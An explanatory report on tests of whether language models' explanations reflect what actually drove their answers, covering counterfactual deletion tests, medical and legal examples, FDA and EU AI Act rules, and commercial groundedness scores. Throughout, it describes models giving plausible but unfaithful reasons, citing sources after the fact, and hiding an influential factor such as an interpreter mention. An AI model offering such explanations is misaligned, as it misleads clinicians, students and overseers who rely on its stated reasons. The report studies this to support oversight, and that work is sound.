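# Automated checks of whether language models' explanations reflect their reasoning, in healthcare, law and education

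## What it means for an explanation to reflect a model's reasoning

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Hospitals, law firms and schools use such models to suggest diagnoses, apply statutes and grade essays. A model will nearly always give a reason for its answer when asked, and the reason usually reads well, but it may not be what led to the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it states the factors that produced the model's answer. They have built software checks for faithfulness, most of which change the question in some way and test whether the answer changes.

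### A newborn with a heart defect

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) work through one such check on a question from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother has a history of alcohol use disorder and took lithium. The task is to choose what further tests will most likely show. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, chose low parathyroid hormone, giving DiGeorge syndrome as the reason. This is the textbook answer, because the syndrome is a chromosome deletion that often causes heart defects, a cleft palate and underdeveloped parathyroid glands together.

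The model listed five concepts behind its choice. The first was "congenital dysmorphic features", meaning the jaw and the palate. Bolla and colleagues deleted those features from the question and asked again, and the answer stayed the same. When they deleted the heart defect instead, the model switched to another option, an X-ray sign of a blocked bowel.

So the answer was correct. The reason given, the jaw and palate, was plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, because any paediatrician would expect to see those findings cited. It was also grounded, meaning that the documents supplied to the model support it, because the case description includes both findings. (Many commercial products call groundedness "faithfulness", which causes a lot of confusion.) But by this test the reason was not faithful, because the answer did not depend on it.

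None of the four properties guarantees any other. The first row of the table below is the real case, and the other rows are invented variations that each have just one of the properties.

| Answer | Stated reason | What moved the answer | Correct | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low parathyroid hormone | Jaw and palate | Heart defect | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low parathyroid hormone | A family history of gout, which the model made up | Heart defect | Yes | No | No | No |
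| Malformed tricuspid valve | A scan of the valve, which the model made up | The mother's lithium | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cataracts | The baby's weight, as recorded | A habit of picking the last option | No | No | Yes | No |
| Blocked bowel | "The second option is usually right" | A habit of picking the second option | No | No | No | Yes |

The difference between a grounded explanation and a faithful one is probably the hardest to see, and it matters most for tools that retrieve and cite documents, such as legal research assistants. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can answer "Berlin" from its training, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is accurate, even though the document did not influence the answer.

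Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations can be moved to a different passage. They had a small open model answer questions from five passages, with a citation after every sentence. Then they copied four words of the model's sentence into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for about 3% on a set built from web pages.

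### Why a reader can judge plausibility but not faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for the distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

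Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility because it depends only on whether they find the explanation convincing. They cannot judge faithfulness this way because it depends on the model's internal reasoning, which they cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations. For the same reason, experts cannot create an answer key by labeling explanations as faithful or unfaithful. Comparing explanations with the correct answer does not help either, since a wrong answer also has causes and a faithful explanation should state them.

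They also reject judging an explanation by whether it helps users make better decisions. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

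*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the scoring sheets that medical schools use to grade trainees' notes, along with newer benchmarks for models. The scoring sheets are generally based on the assumption that what trainees write is a meaningful account of what they thought, which was already somewhat doubtful for people. When applied to a model, a scoring sheet can show that a reason is present and medically sound, but not that it led to the answer.

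In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's step-by-step reasoning influenced a later one. They took two open models' reasoning on simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence to see which earlier sentences it depended on. Then 80 people with university degrees, who could earn a bonus for a good score, tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the majority choice was right only about 40% of the time. In one example, the sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", even though the options included the sentence that gave the distance.

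The test is somewhat harsh on the readers because it counts a sentence as influential if removing it changes what the model writes later, even if the final answer stays the same. Still, a clinician or lawyer who reads a model's working to see how one step led to another makes much the same kind of judgement.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that, whatever test of faithfulness is used, a determined critic can always find a case where an explanation fails, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and always leaves something out. They therefore want faithfulness to be judged by degree, for a particular model and task, rather than with a yes-or-no verdict.

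### Types of explanation

There are several kinds of explanation, and a check that works on one may not apply to another. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes some of these kinds by the order in which the model produces its text. When a model explains itself after answering, it first draws an answer y to the question x from p(y | x), and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y). The explanation comes too late to have influenced the answer, so it can at best be an accurate report of how the model reached it.

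A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The model draws a trace r from p(r | x) and then an answer from p(y | x, r). The trace can therefore affect the answer, which is an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, but the model does not have to rely on it. The prompt in the newborn case listed the reasoning and the key factors before the answer letter, yet the answer did not depend on the jaw and palate.

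An explanation can also be a list of influential input passages, which the model does not have to write. Separate software can score each word of the input, for instance by deleting or masking it and measuring how much the output changes. For the newborn, such a list might put the heart defect at the top and the cleft palate near the bottom. However, scoring words one at a time can understate their importance. If the small jaw and the cleft palate each make the other redundant, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score low even though together they may matter a lot.

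### What the user of a hosted model can see

A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also reads or changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text).

The companies that sell access to the leading models withhold both, along with most of the reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page, customers never receive the raw trace of a Claude model. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent Claude models the developer has to turn the summary on. Some Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's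 raw thoughts.

This rules out some tests. Levy and colleagues could delete a sentence from a trace only because their models allowed it. An organisation can do the same by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such model, which outputs its raw trace. But few schools or law firms have the hardware or specialist staff to run a model. Most of them, like most hospitals, buy a product built on a hosted model, so they can only change the input and read the output.

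### Changing something and watching the answer

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to compare with its explanation. But an explanation implies how the model would answer if the facts were different, so nearly all the tests change one or more facts in the question and check whether the model answers that way. Researchers call the altered question a counterfactual. The newborn example is a deletion test, which removes a fact the explanation cites and asks the model again.

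*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. When explaining a function called randomNum(max, min), Google's Gemma-3-27B model wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error, so the researchers changed them to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

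The 30 responses are there for a reason. A model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. As *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because of how the hardware runs, and some models do not let users set it at all. An answer can therefore change for no reason connected with the edit. A chance flip is a change of answer that would have occurred on asking again with nothing altered. To allow for it, a tester has to compare two rates:

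effect of a fact = P(answer changes | fact deleted) − P(answer changes | nothing deleted)

A study that edits a fact and counts how often the model's answer changes can mislead if it has no baseline for comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA cases, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence in each case without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They prefer rewording to asking the same question again as the main comparison, because editing a fact also changes the wording, and models react to wording.

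In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, the model cited a passage every time before they doctored it and 79% to 90% of the time afterward. The high rate afterward is therefore not evidence that the doctoring caused the model to cite the passage.

In the newborn case, Bolla and colleagues also reworded the question three ways, and the model answered one version with a different chromosome disorder. A single switch after deleting the heart defect could therefore be partly chance. The answer stayed the same when the jaw and palate findings were deleted, which shows that the model didn't need them while the heart defect was still in the text, but they may still have had some influence. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion can leave other clues in place or make the text read oddly, so their score may be too high or too low.

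So far, access to a model's internals has not removed the need for such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's activations, and none helped a second model predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour.

When answers are free text rather than a letter, testers also have to decide whether two answers differ. They usually use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's text. Levy and colleagues had one rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 10, counted only the clear cases at either end of the scale, and found no mistakes when they checked 200 of its ratings by hand. Other judges may be less reliable than their agreement rates suggest, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they are reading. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judge models in which the raw percentage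 of agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than the figure corrected for chance.

### When a check is ready for production

Many of these checks work in research papers. A check is ready for production when it runs on live traffic at an acceptable cost, has known error rates on the task at hand, and has someone maintaining it.

The cost of a check depends mostly on how many times each query is repeated. The newborn test took six queries, one for the original question and one for each cited concept, but would take 180 with 30 responses to each version. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation, with 5 to 15 different edits, costs roughly $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that when a cheaper model runs it. A study can easily afford this, but a hospital service that answers 1,000 questions a day would pay $1,000 to $2,000 a day to check them all with the more expensive model,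 so it would probably check a sample.

A check's accuracy depends on how often it passes unfaithful explanations and how often it fails faithful ones. Both rates are hard to measure because people rarely know what caused a model's answer. Rates measured on exam questions also may not hold for discharge letters or student essays.

Checkers need maintenance, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's documentation lists 19 Claude models, and a request to turn off the reasoning step works on some of them and returns an error on others. A checker written for one model can break on the next. Even if it keeps running, its error rates were measured on the old model and have to be measured again on the new one.

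## What medical software rules and European AI law ask of an explanation

In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, people affected by some AI-assisted decisions have a right to an explanation. Neither regime includes a test of whether an explanation is faithful. They mostly require evidence a professional can check, or reasons the person affected can understand, and an unfaithful explanation can provide both. A 2025 ruling on a credit score by the EU's highest court comes closest to requiring more.

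### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows where the agency intends to focus its oversight.

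Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines. It must support decisions by health professionals, so an app that advises patients does not qualify. Its purpose must include letting the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that meets all four can be sold without FDA clearance, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to show clinicians some kind of explanation.

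Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript, has the full text. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs as input, including how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, with the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
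- relevant information about the particular patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected

Developers can take a different approach as long as clinicians can still review the basis for the recommendation.

The product's purpose, required inputs and validation results are the same for every patient, so only the patient-specific information could show why the software recommended something for a particular patient. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient", for instance by seeing the patient's data matched to the criteria in a practice guideline.

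Most of this list dates from the previous version of the guidance, issued in 2022. According to the law firm Covington, the main changes are in other parts of the guidance. The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer a list of options, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has also moved its objection to time-critical uses to the fourth criterion, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry cannot do a proper review. And it puts more weight on usability, asking developers to show the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a review by the law firm Cooley, notes that the FDA no longer treats every risk score as a reason to regulate.

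The change on single recommendations makes the explanation more important, because a clinician who sees only one option has less to compare it with. But the guidance contains almost nothing about AI. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method a developer might describe, and Covington notes that it does not settle how products such as medical chatbots could meet the criteria.

### Whether an unfaithful explanation would qualify

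One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines. The output includes a description of how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria. If the developers wrote those criteria into the program as fixed rules, the matching criteria produced the list, so the description is both a faithful explanation and evidence that a clinician can review.

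A language model's explanation can differ from the reasoning that produced its answer, as in the "Berlin" example. The model might choose a treatment for one reason but explain it by listing the guideline criteria that support it. A clinician could confirm every laboratory value and every criterion without learning why the model chose that treatment.

Another of the FDA's examples suggests that this might not be enough. In it, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. The FDA classes the software as a device for several reasons, including that clinicians have no information to help them "understand the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Taken literally, this wording calls for a faithful explanation, since a list of variables that had no influence would not satisfy it.

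But the mammogram software offered no such explanation. The FDA does not discuss software that lists the wrong key variables, and it does not ask developers to check the list. The first item on GPT-4o-mini's list in the newborn case made no difference to its answer, but the list would have looked fine to a clinician. The only testing the FDA mentions for the fourth criterion is usability testing, which it says developers may need in some cases. Such tests can show whether clinicians understand an explanation, but not whether it matches how the model reached its answer.

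So a well-referenced but unfaithful explanation would probably satisfy the FDA in practice. A developer could argue that "basis" means the medical evidence for a recommendation, and most of the guidance supports that reading. In another example, the FDA classes software that ranks depression treatments as a device because users cannot get the full reports of the studies behind it. The software also does not identify the studies that best match the patient or show other considerations such as drug warnings, which the FDA gives as further reasons. The developer could fix all of this by supplying better documents, and could use one of the many citation-checking products to confirm that those documents support the recommendation.

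### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of how people use it or because it is part of a regulated product.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including education and the administration of justice. The European Commission's examples for education include systems that grade tests, quizzes and exams counting towards a final evaluation. Its examples for the courts, in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, include systems that draft judgments. The entry on justice covers systems that help judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution, so an AI research assistant that a law firm uses to advise clients would normally fall outside it.

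Medical devices are classed as high-risk mainly through the product route. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess the product. This route excludes simple devices that manufacturers can assess themselves.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows them beside the old ones. The two provisions that matter most for explanations are Article 86, the right to an explanation, and Article 13, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent to the organisations that use them.

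| Provision | Systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Annex III uses, such as exam grading and drafting judgments | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 | Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments do not change Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. The Article 86 right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a student could rely on the right before then.

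The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. The exemption refers to the whole Act, so on a literal reading it exempts them from Article 86 too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a grading product sold only to private schools could stay exempt for longer. How long a product stays exempt may depend on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change.

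### What the Act requires an explanation to contain

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

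The organisation that used the system, such as a school, has to explain its own decision. Suppose software proposes a low mark for an exam essay and a teacher confirms it. The school could explain that the software suggested the mark, that the teacher reviewed it, and that the essay was poorly organised. This explanation is clear and may honestly describe what the teacher thought. It could satisfy Article 86 even if the software had marked the essay down for its length.

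No official text defines "meaningful" in a way that rules out false explanations, though one could argue that a false explanation is not meaningful. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, maintains that Article 86 has to enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That purpose is a good argument for faithfulness. If a student appeals by showing that the essay was well organised, the appeal will fail if organisation did not affect the mark.

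Patients get less from Article 86 than students do, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage, but the Act covers most diagnostic software as a regulated product instead, so a patient whose doctor relied on such software has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Article 13 does cover medical devices, but the information it requires goes to the hospital, not the patient. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* quotes the article, which requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for its users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The maker must also supply complete and correct instructions. These describe the system in general, and the requirement to be correct does not extend to each explanation the system writes. A guide for engineers, aai-institute's *Transparency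 and Provision of Information*, recommends explainability techniques as one way to comply.

These duties may be reduced for medical devices. The 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit several of them, including those in Article 13, where the rules for a product already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties.

### The ruling on credit scores

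The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has its own right to an explanation. The case that defined it began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract of €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

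According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court also rejected a detailed description of every step, so a company that handed over a language model's complete reasoning trace would probably not meet the requirement either.

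The words "actually applied" come closest in any of these rules to requiring faithfulness, because an invented reason, however convincing, does not describe the procedure actually applied. The Court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual. A company using a scoring formula can change the customer's income and recalculate the score exactly, but a company using a language model would also have to allow for its answer changing by chance. The Court did not say how a company should do this or how accurate the result would have to be.

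Businesses cannot avoid the duty to explain just by claiming a trade secret. They have to give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the customer may see. This is awkward for a company that uses a hosted model, because it has neither the weights nor the full reasoning trace to hand over.

The GDPR right covers automated decisions, so the ruling would not normally apply when a doctor or teacher treats the software's suggestion as one consideration among several. Article 86 is broader in this respect because it includes decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. A commentary from AlgoSoc, written shortly before the EU adopted the Act, questioned what Article 86 would add for anyone who already had a right under the GDPR, but concluded that it could still be useful. Where both might apply, the GDPR right takes precedence.

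### No official test or threshold

Neither the FDA nor the EU has specified a test for faithfulness, a passing score or an acceptable error rate, and no standards body appears to have done so. Such a test could eventually come from the European standards whose delay led to the postponement. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they cover which systems are high-risk, not how good their explanations have to be. For now, a hospital or school that wants faithful explanations has to choose its own checks and thresholds and test them before deployment.

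### Why reviewing the evidence may protect patients better

There is a good argument that the rules require enough of an explanation. Suppose that software recommends an antibiotic, and the doctor checks the guideline and the patient's allergies, kidney function and test results, and finds that they all support the drug. The patient then gets a suitable treatment, whatever led the model to suggest it. Now suppose that the model recommends a drug because of the patient's fever, and its explanation accurately gives that reason, but the model has missed an allergy. The explanation would pass a faithfulness check even though the recommendation is dangerous. A doctor who reviewed the record would catch the mistake.

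Clinicians can also do this kind of review themselves, but they cannot see a model's reasons. The law often treats people the same way. An appeal court examines the reasons in a judgment and whether they support the result, and does not usually try to find out what else the judge was thinking.

The argument is strong for a single patient, provided that the doctor does the review. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Cooley fairly criticizes the agency for citing only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute as evidence, but a doctor can still go wrong by reading only the evidence the software selected. A model's explanation can be accurate and still mislead the doctor if it leaves out a finding that points the other way. The FDA's advice to flag missing data helps only a little, because the finding is in the record and the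 model has not mentioned it.

Reviewing cases one at a time also cannot reveal a pattern across them. Imagine that a guideline supports both home and hospital dialysis for many patients, and that a model tends to suggest the hospital when the record mentions an interpreter. Each recommendation would pass a doctor's review because the evidence supports either choice. To find the problem, someone would have to add or remove the mention of an interpreter in many records and compare the model's recommendations.

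Grading is harder still, because the evidence rarely determines what the mark should be. Two competent teachers can give the same essay different marks and each point to passages that justify theirs. A student who reviews the evidence may find that it supports both the mark they got and a higher one, so to contest the mark they need to know what lowered it.

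## What production evaluation tools and composite scores measure

A hospital or school choosing its own checks will probably start with commercial software. Several products offer a "faithfulness" score that measures groundedness, meaning whether the source text supports the answer. Among research tools for medicine, FAITH checks whether an answer's claims are medically true, and one part of the composite score LExT tests whether the answer depends on particular words in the case.

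### How the usual "faithfulness" score works

Developers mostly use the score on systems that fetch documents relevant to a question and pass them to the model along with it. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page from the open-source library that popularised the score, describes three steps:

1. Split the model's response into separate claims.
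2. Check whether the retrieved documents support each claim. A judge model usually does this, though a small, free classifier can do it instead.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

score = claims supported by the retrieved documents ÷ all claims in the response

In Ragas' example, the document describes Albert Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The response says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The document supports the country but not the date, so the score is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

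The score depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a monitoring software company, recommends many small yes-or-no decisions instead of a single mark out of five, because such marks vary between runs. The guide also warns that judges tend to pass any statement their own knowledge supports, so the prompt has to forbid outside knowledge. It tells the judge not to count "I don't know" as a claim, since that would penalise honest answers. In the sample code, a response with no factual claims scores a perfect 1.0.

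This is a sensible way to catch invented facts. It needs no answer key, so it can run on real questions as they arrive, and developers can use the list of unsupported claims to see what to fix.

### A perfect score for an unfaithful explanation

Take the imaginary model that tends to suggest hospital dialysis when a patient's record mentions an interpreter. Suppose that the record also says that the patient has arthritis in both hands and lives alone. The software retrieves the record and a guideline, which says that hospital dialysis may suit people who would struggle with the equipment at home. The model recommends the hospital and gives three reasons:

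| Claim in the explanation | Where the support is | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has arthritis in both hands | Record | Yes |
| The patient lives alone | Record | Yes |
| Hospital dialysis may suit people who would struggle with the equipment | Guideline | Yes |

The score is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0. Suppose a tester runs the case 30 times unchanged, and the model recommends the hospital 27 times. It does so 26 times when the arthritis is removed, but only 6 times when the mention of an interpreter is removed. The interpreter affected the recommendation far more than the arthritis did, yet it doesn't appear in the explanation. The score would still be 1.0, because the calculation uses only the explanation and the documents.

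A more faithful explanation would score lower. If the model had written that the patient needs an interpreter, and that people who need interpreters cope badly with dialysis at home, the score would be 0.5, because the record supports the first claim and nothing supports the second. A developer who used the score to choose between two models, or two prompts, would pick the one whose explanation left out the real reason.

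A low score can be evidence of where an answer came from. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Faithfulness*, which documents another version of the score, treats a low score as a sign that the model is relying on its training instead of the retrieved documents. That is reasonable, since a claim that appears in none of the documents probably came from somewhere else. But the page also takes a supported claim to mean that the model "is grounding its output in the provided context". That does not follow, because the answer in the "Berlin" example would get a perfect score.

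### The confusion over the word

The Ragas entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* mixes up the two meanings of "faithfulness". It gives the Ragas formula but files the score under explainability and transparency, on the grounds that it measures whether explanations "accurately reflect the true factors behind model outputs". The formula cannot measure this. The entry also lists counterfactual and input-change tests as examples of reliable faithfulness metrics, although the Ragas score uses neither. The OECD states that it does not vet the entries, but a compliance officer looking for an explainability tool could easily choose the wrong one.

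Microsoft's website has clearer names for both ideas. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), listed among the company's research publications, uses "unfaithful" for explanations that don't reflect a model's reasoning, while the check in the company's commercial product is called "groundedness detection".

Vendors calculate the score differently. DeepEval, another evaluation library, has a *Faithfulness* metric that counts a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts" in the retrieved text. If a response added that Einstein played the violin, Ragas would count the claim as unsupported because the document doesn't mention it, but the claim would count as truthful under DeepEval's definition. A detailed medical explanation could score 1.0 under that definition even if the software had retrieved only a table of contents, because nothing in the table of contents would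 contradict it. However, according to the FAQ on the same page, claims missing from the retrieved text do count as unfaithful, which contradicts the definition. DeepEval's default passing mark is 0.5.

Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, the documentation for a monitoring service that uses the Ragas score, describes the last step in calculating it as dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total number of statements. Taken literally, that formula would give a fully supported answer 0 instead of 1, so it is worth checking the formulas before comparing scores from two products.

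### What the commercial products compare

Databricks, a data and AI company, offers the Ragas score through MLflow, a popular open-source tool for developing and testing AI systems. Splunk's *Context Adherence* describes a similar check in another monitoring product. The check flags responses containing information that was not in the text given to the model.

The large cloud providers sell checks of the same kind. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* compares a response with sources the customer supplies, and has a setting for medical text. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites unsupported text. In Microsoft's example, it changes a patient's name in a summary from Kevin to Jane to match the source.

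Software that corrects a model's output to match the record is useful for summaries but risky for explanations. For example, a model might misread a potassium level of 4.1 as 6.1, recommend treatment for high potassium and give the wrong figure as its reason. If the software changed the figure to 4.1, the explanation would match the record but no longer show the mistake that led to the recommendation.

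AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check from Amazon's cloud business that compares a response with a reference source and with the user's question. The customer sets a minimum confidence score, and the software can filter out responses that score lower. One version can also check responses that include the model's reasoning, but it still compares them with the source. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Google offers a similar feature.

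Amazon also sells a more unusual check, described in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. The customer uploads a document of rules, such as an insurer's eligibility criteria, and the software turns it into formal logic. A language model then translates each response into the same logic, and the software checks whether the response is consistent with the rules. The result lists the rules that support or contradict the response.

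This can catch some omissions that a grounding score would miss. If a response is consistent with the rules but does not address all the relevant ones, the software points out the unstated assumptions. A hospital could find out that an explanation had left out a required kidney test, but it would not find out about the interpreter, because no rule about dialysis mentions one.

AWS describes the result as a mathematically verifiable explanation of why a statement is correct. The proof shows why the statement complies with the rules, but the model may have made the statement for some other reason. The proof also covers only what the rules have variables for. In one of Amazon's examples, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if the policy has no variable for fake notes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026)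 advertises "up to 99% accuracy" and names healthcare and legal services among the intended users, but even a perfectly accurate check would not show how the model produced its answer.

| Product | What it checks | What it compares this with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Claims in the answer | Retrieved documents | Share of claims supported |
| DeepEval | Claims in the answer | Retrieved documents | Share of claims not contradicted |
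| LatticeFlow AI | Claims in the answer | Retrieved documents | Share of claims supported, with half marks for partial support |
| Databricks' *RAGAS scorers* | The model's output | Retrieved documents | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Splunk | The response | Text supplied to the model | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Microsoft | The response | Sources the customer supplies | Grounded or ungrounded, with an optional correction |
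| AWS, grounding | The response | A reference source and the user's question | Confidence score with a cut-off |
| AWS, automated reasoning | The response | Logical rules taken from the customer's document | Consistent or not, with the rules involved |

None of these checks changes a fact in the question and runs the model again. The closest by name is NoiseSensitivity, one of the 30 Ragas scorers that Databricks lists, which evaluates how sensitive a model is to irrelevant information in the retrieved documents. Databricks does not describe it as altering those documents, and the examples on the page apply scorers to saved records of earlier responses. A scorer that did alter the documents would test whether the answer stayed the same, but it would not compare the result with the reasons the model gave.

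### FAITH, a test of medical facts

A grounding score measures whether a model's claims match the supplied documents, so claims can score well even if the documents are wrong or out of date. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's claims with a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them. The paper uses the Unified Medical Language System, which has 3.4 million medical concepts and more than 23 million relationships.

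The tool FAITH first has GPT-4o break a response into simple claims, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". It then matches "dry cough" and "bronchiectasis" to entries in a medical database and finds the shortest chain of relationships between them. The claim scores well if the chain is short and its relationships resemble the one claimed. It scores worse if the chain runs through very general concepts, since almost anything can be linked that way. The final score, from −1 to 1, is the average over all the claims. FAITH leaves out any claim whose terms it cannot match, so a response can score well even if part of it was not checked.

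Zhou and colleagues asked 20 UK clinicians to grade answers to 16 medical questions, written by two models or taken from the official answers. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' judgements at 0.696, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU, an older measure that counts overlapping words, correlated at 0.081. FAITH's result is good, but each clinician graded only five answers, so the true correlation could be a fair amount higher or lower.

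The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they had faulted. FAITH flagged 59% of these claims, and 65% of the claims it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked. In 84% of the answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, though this is a loose standard if an answer makes only eight or ten claims.

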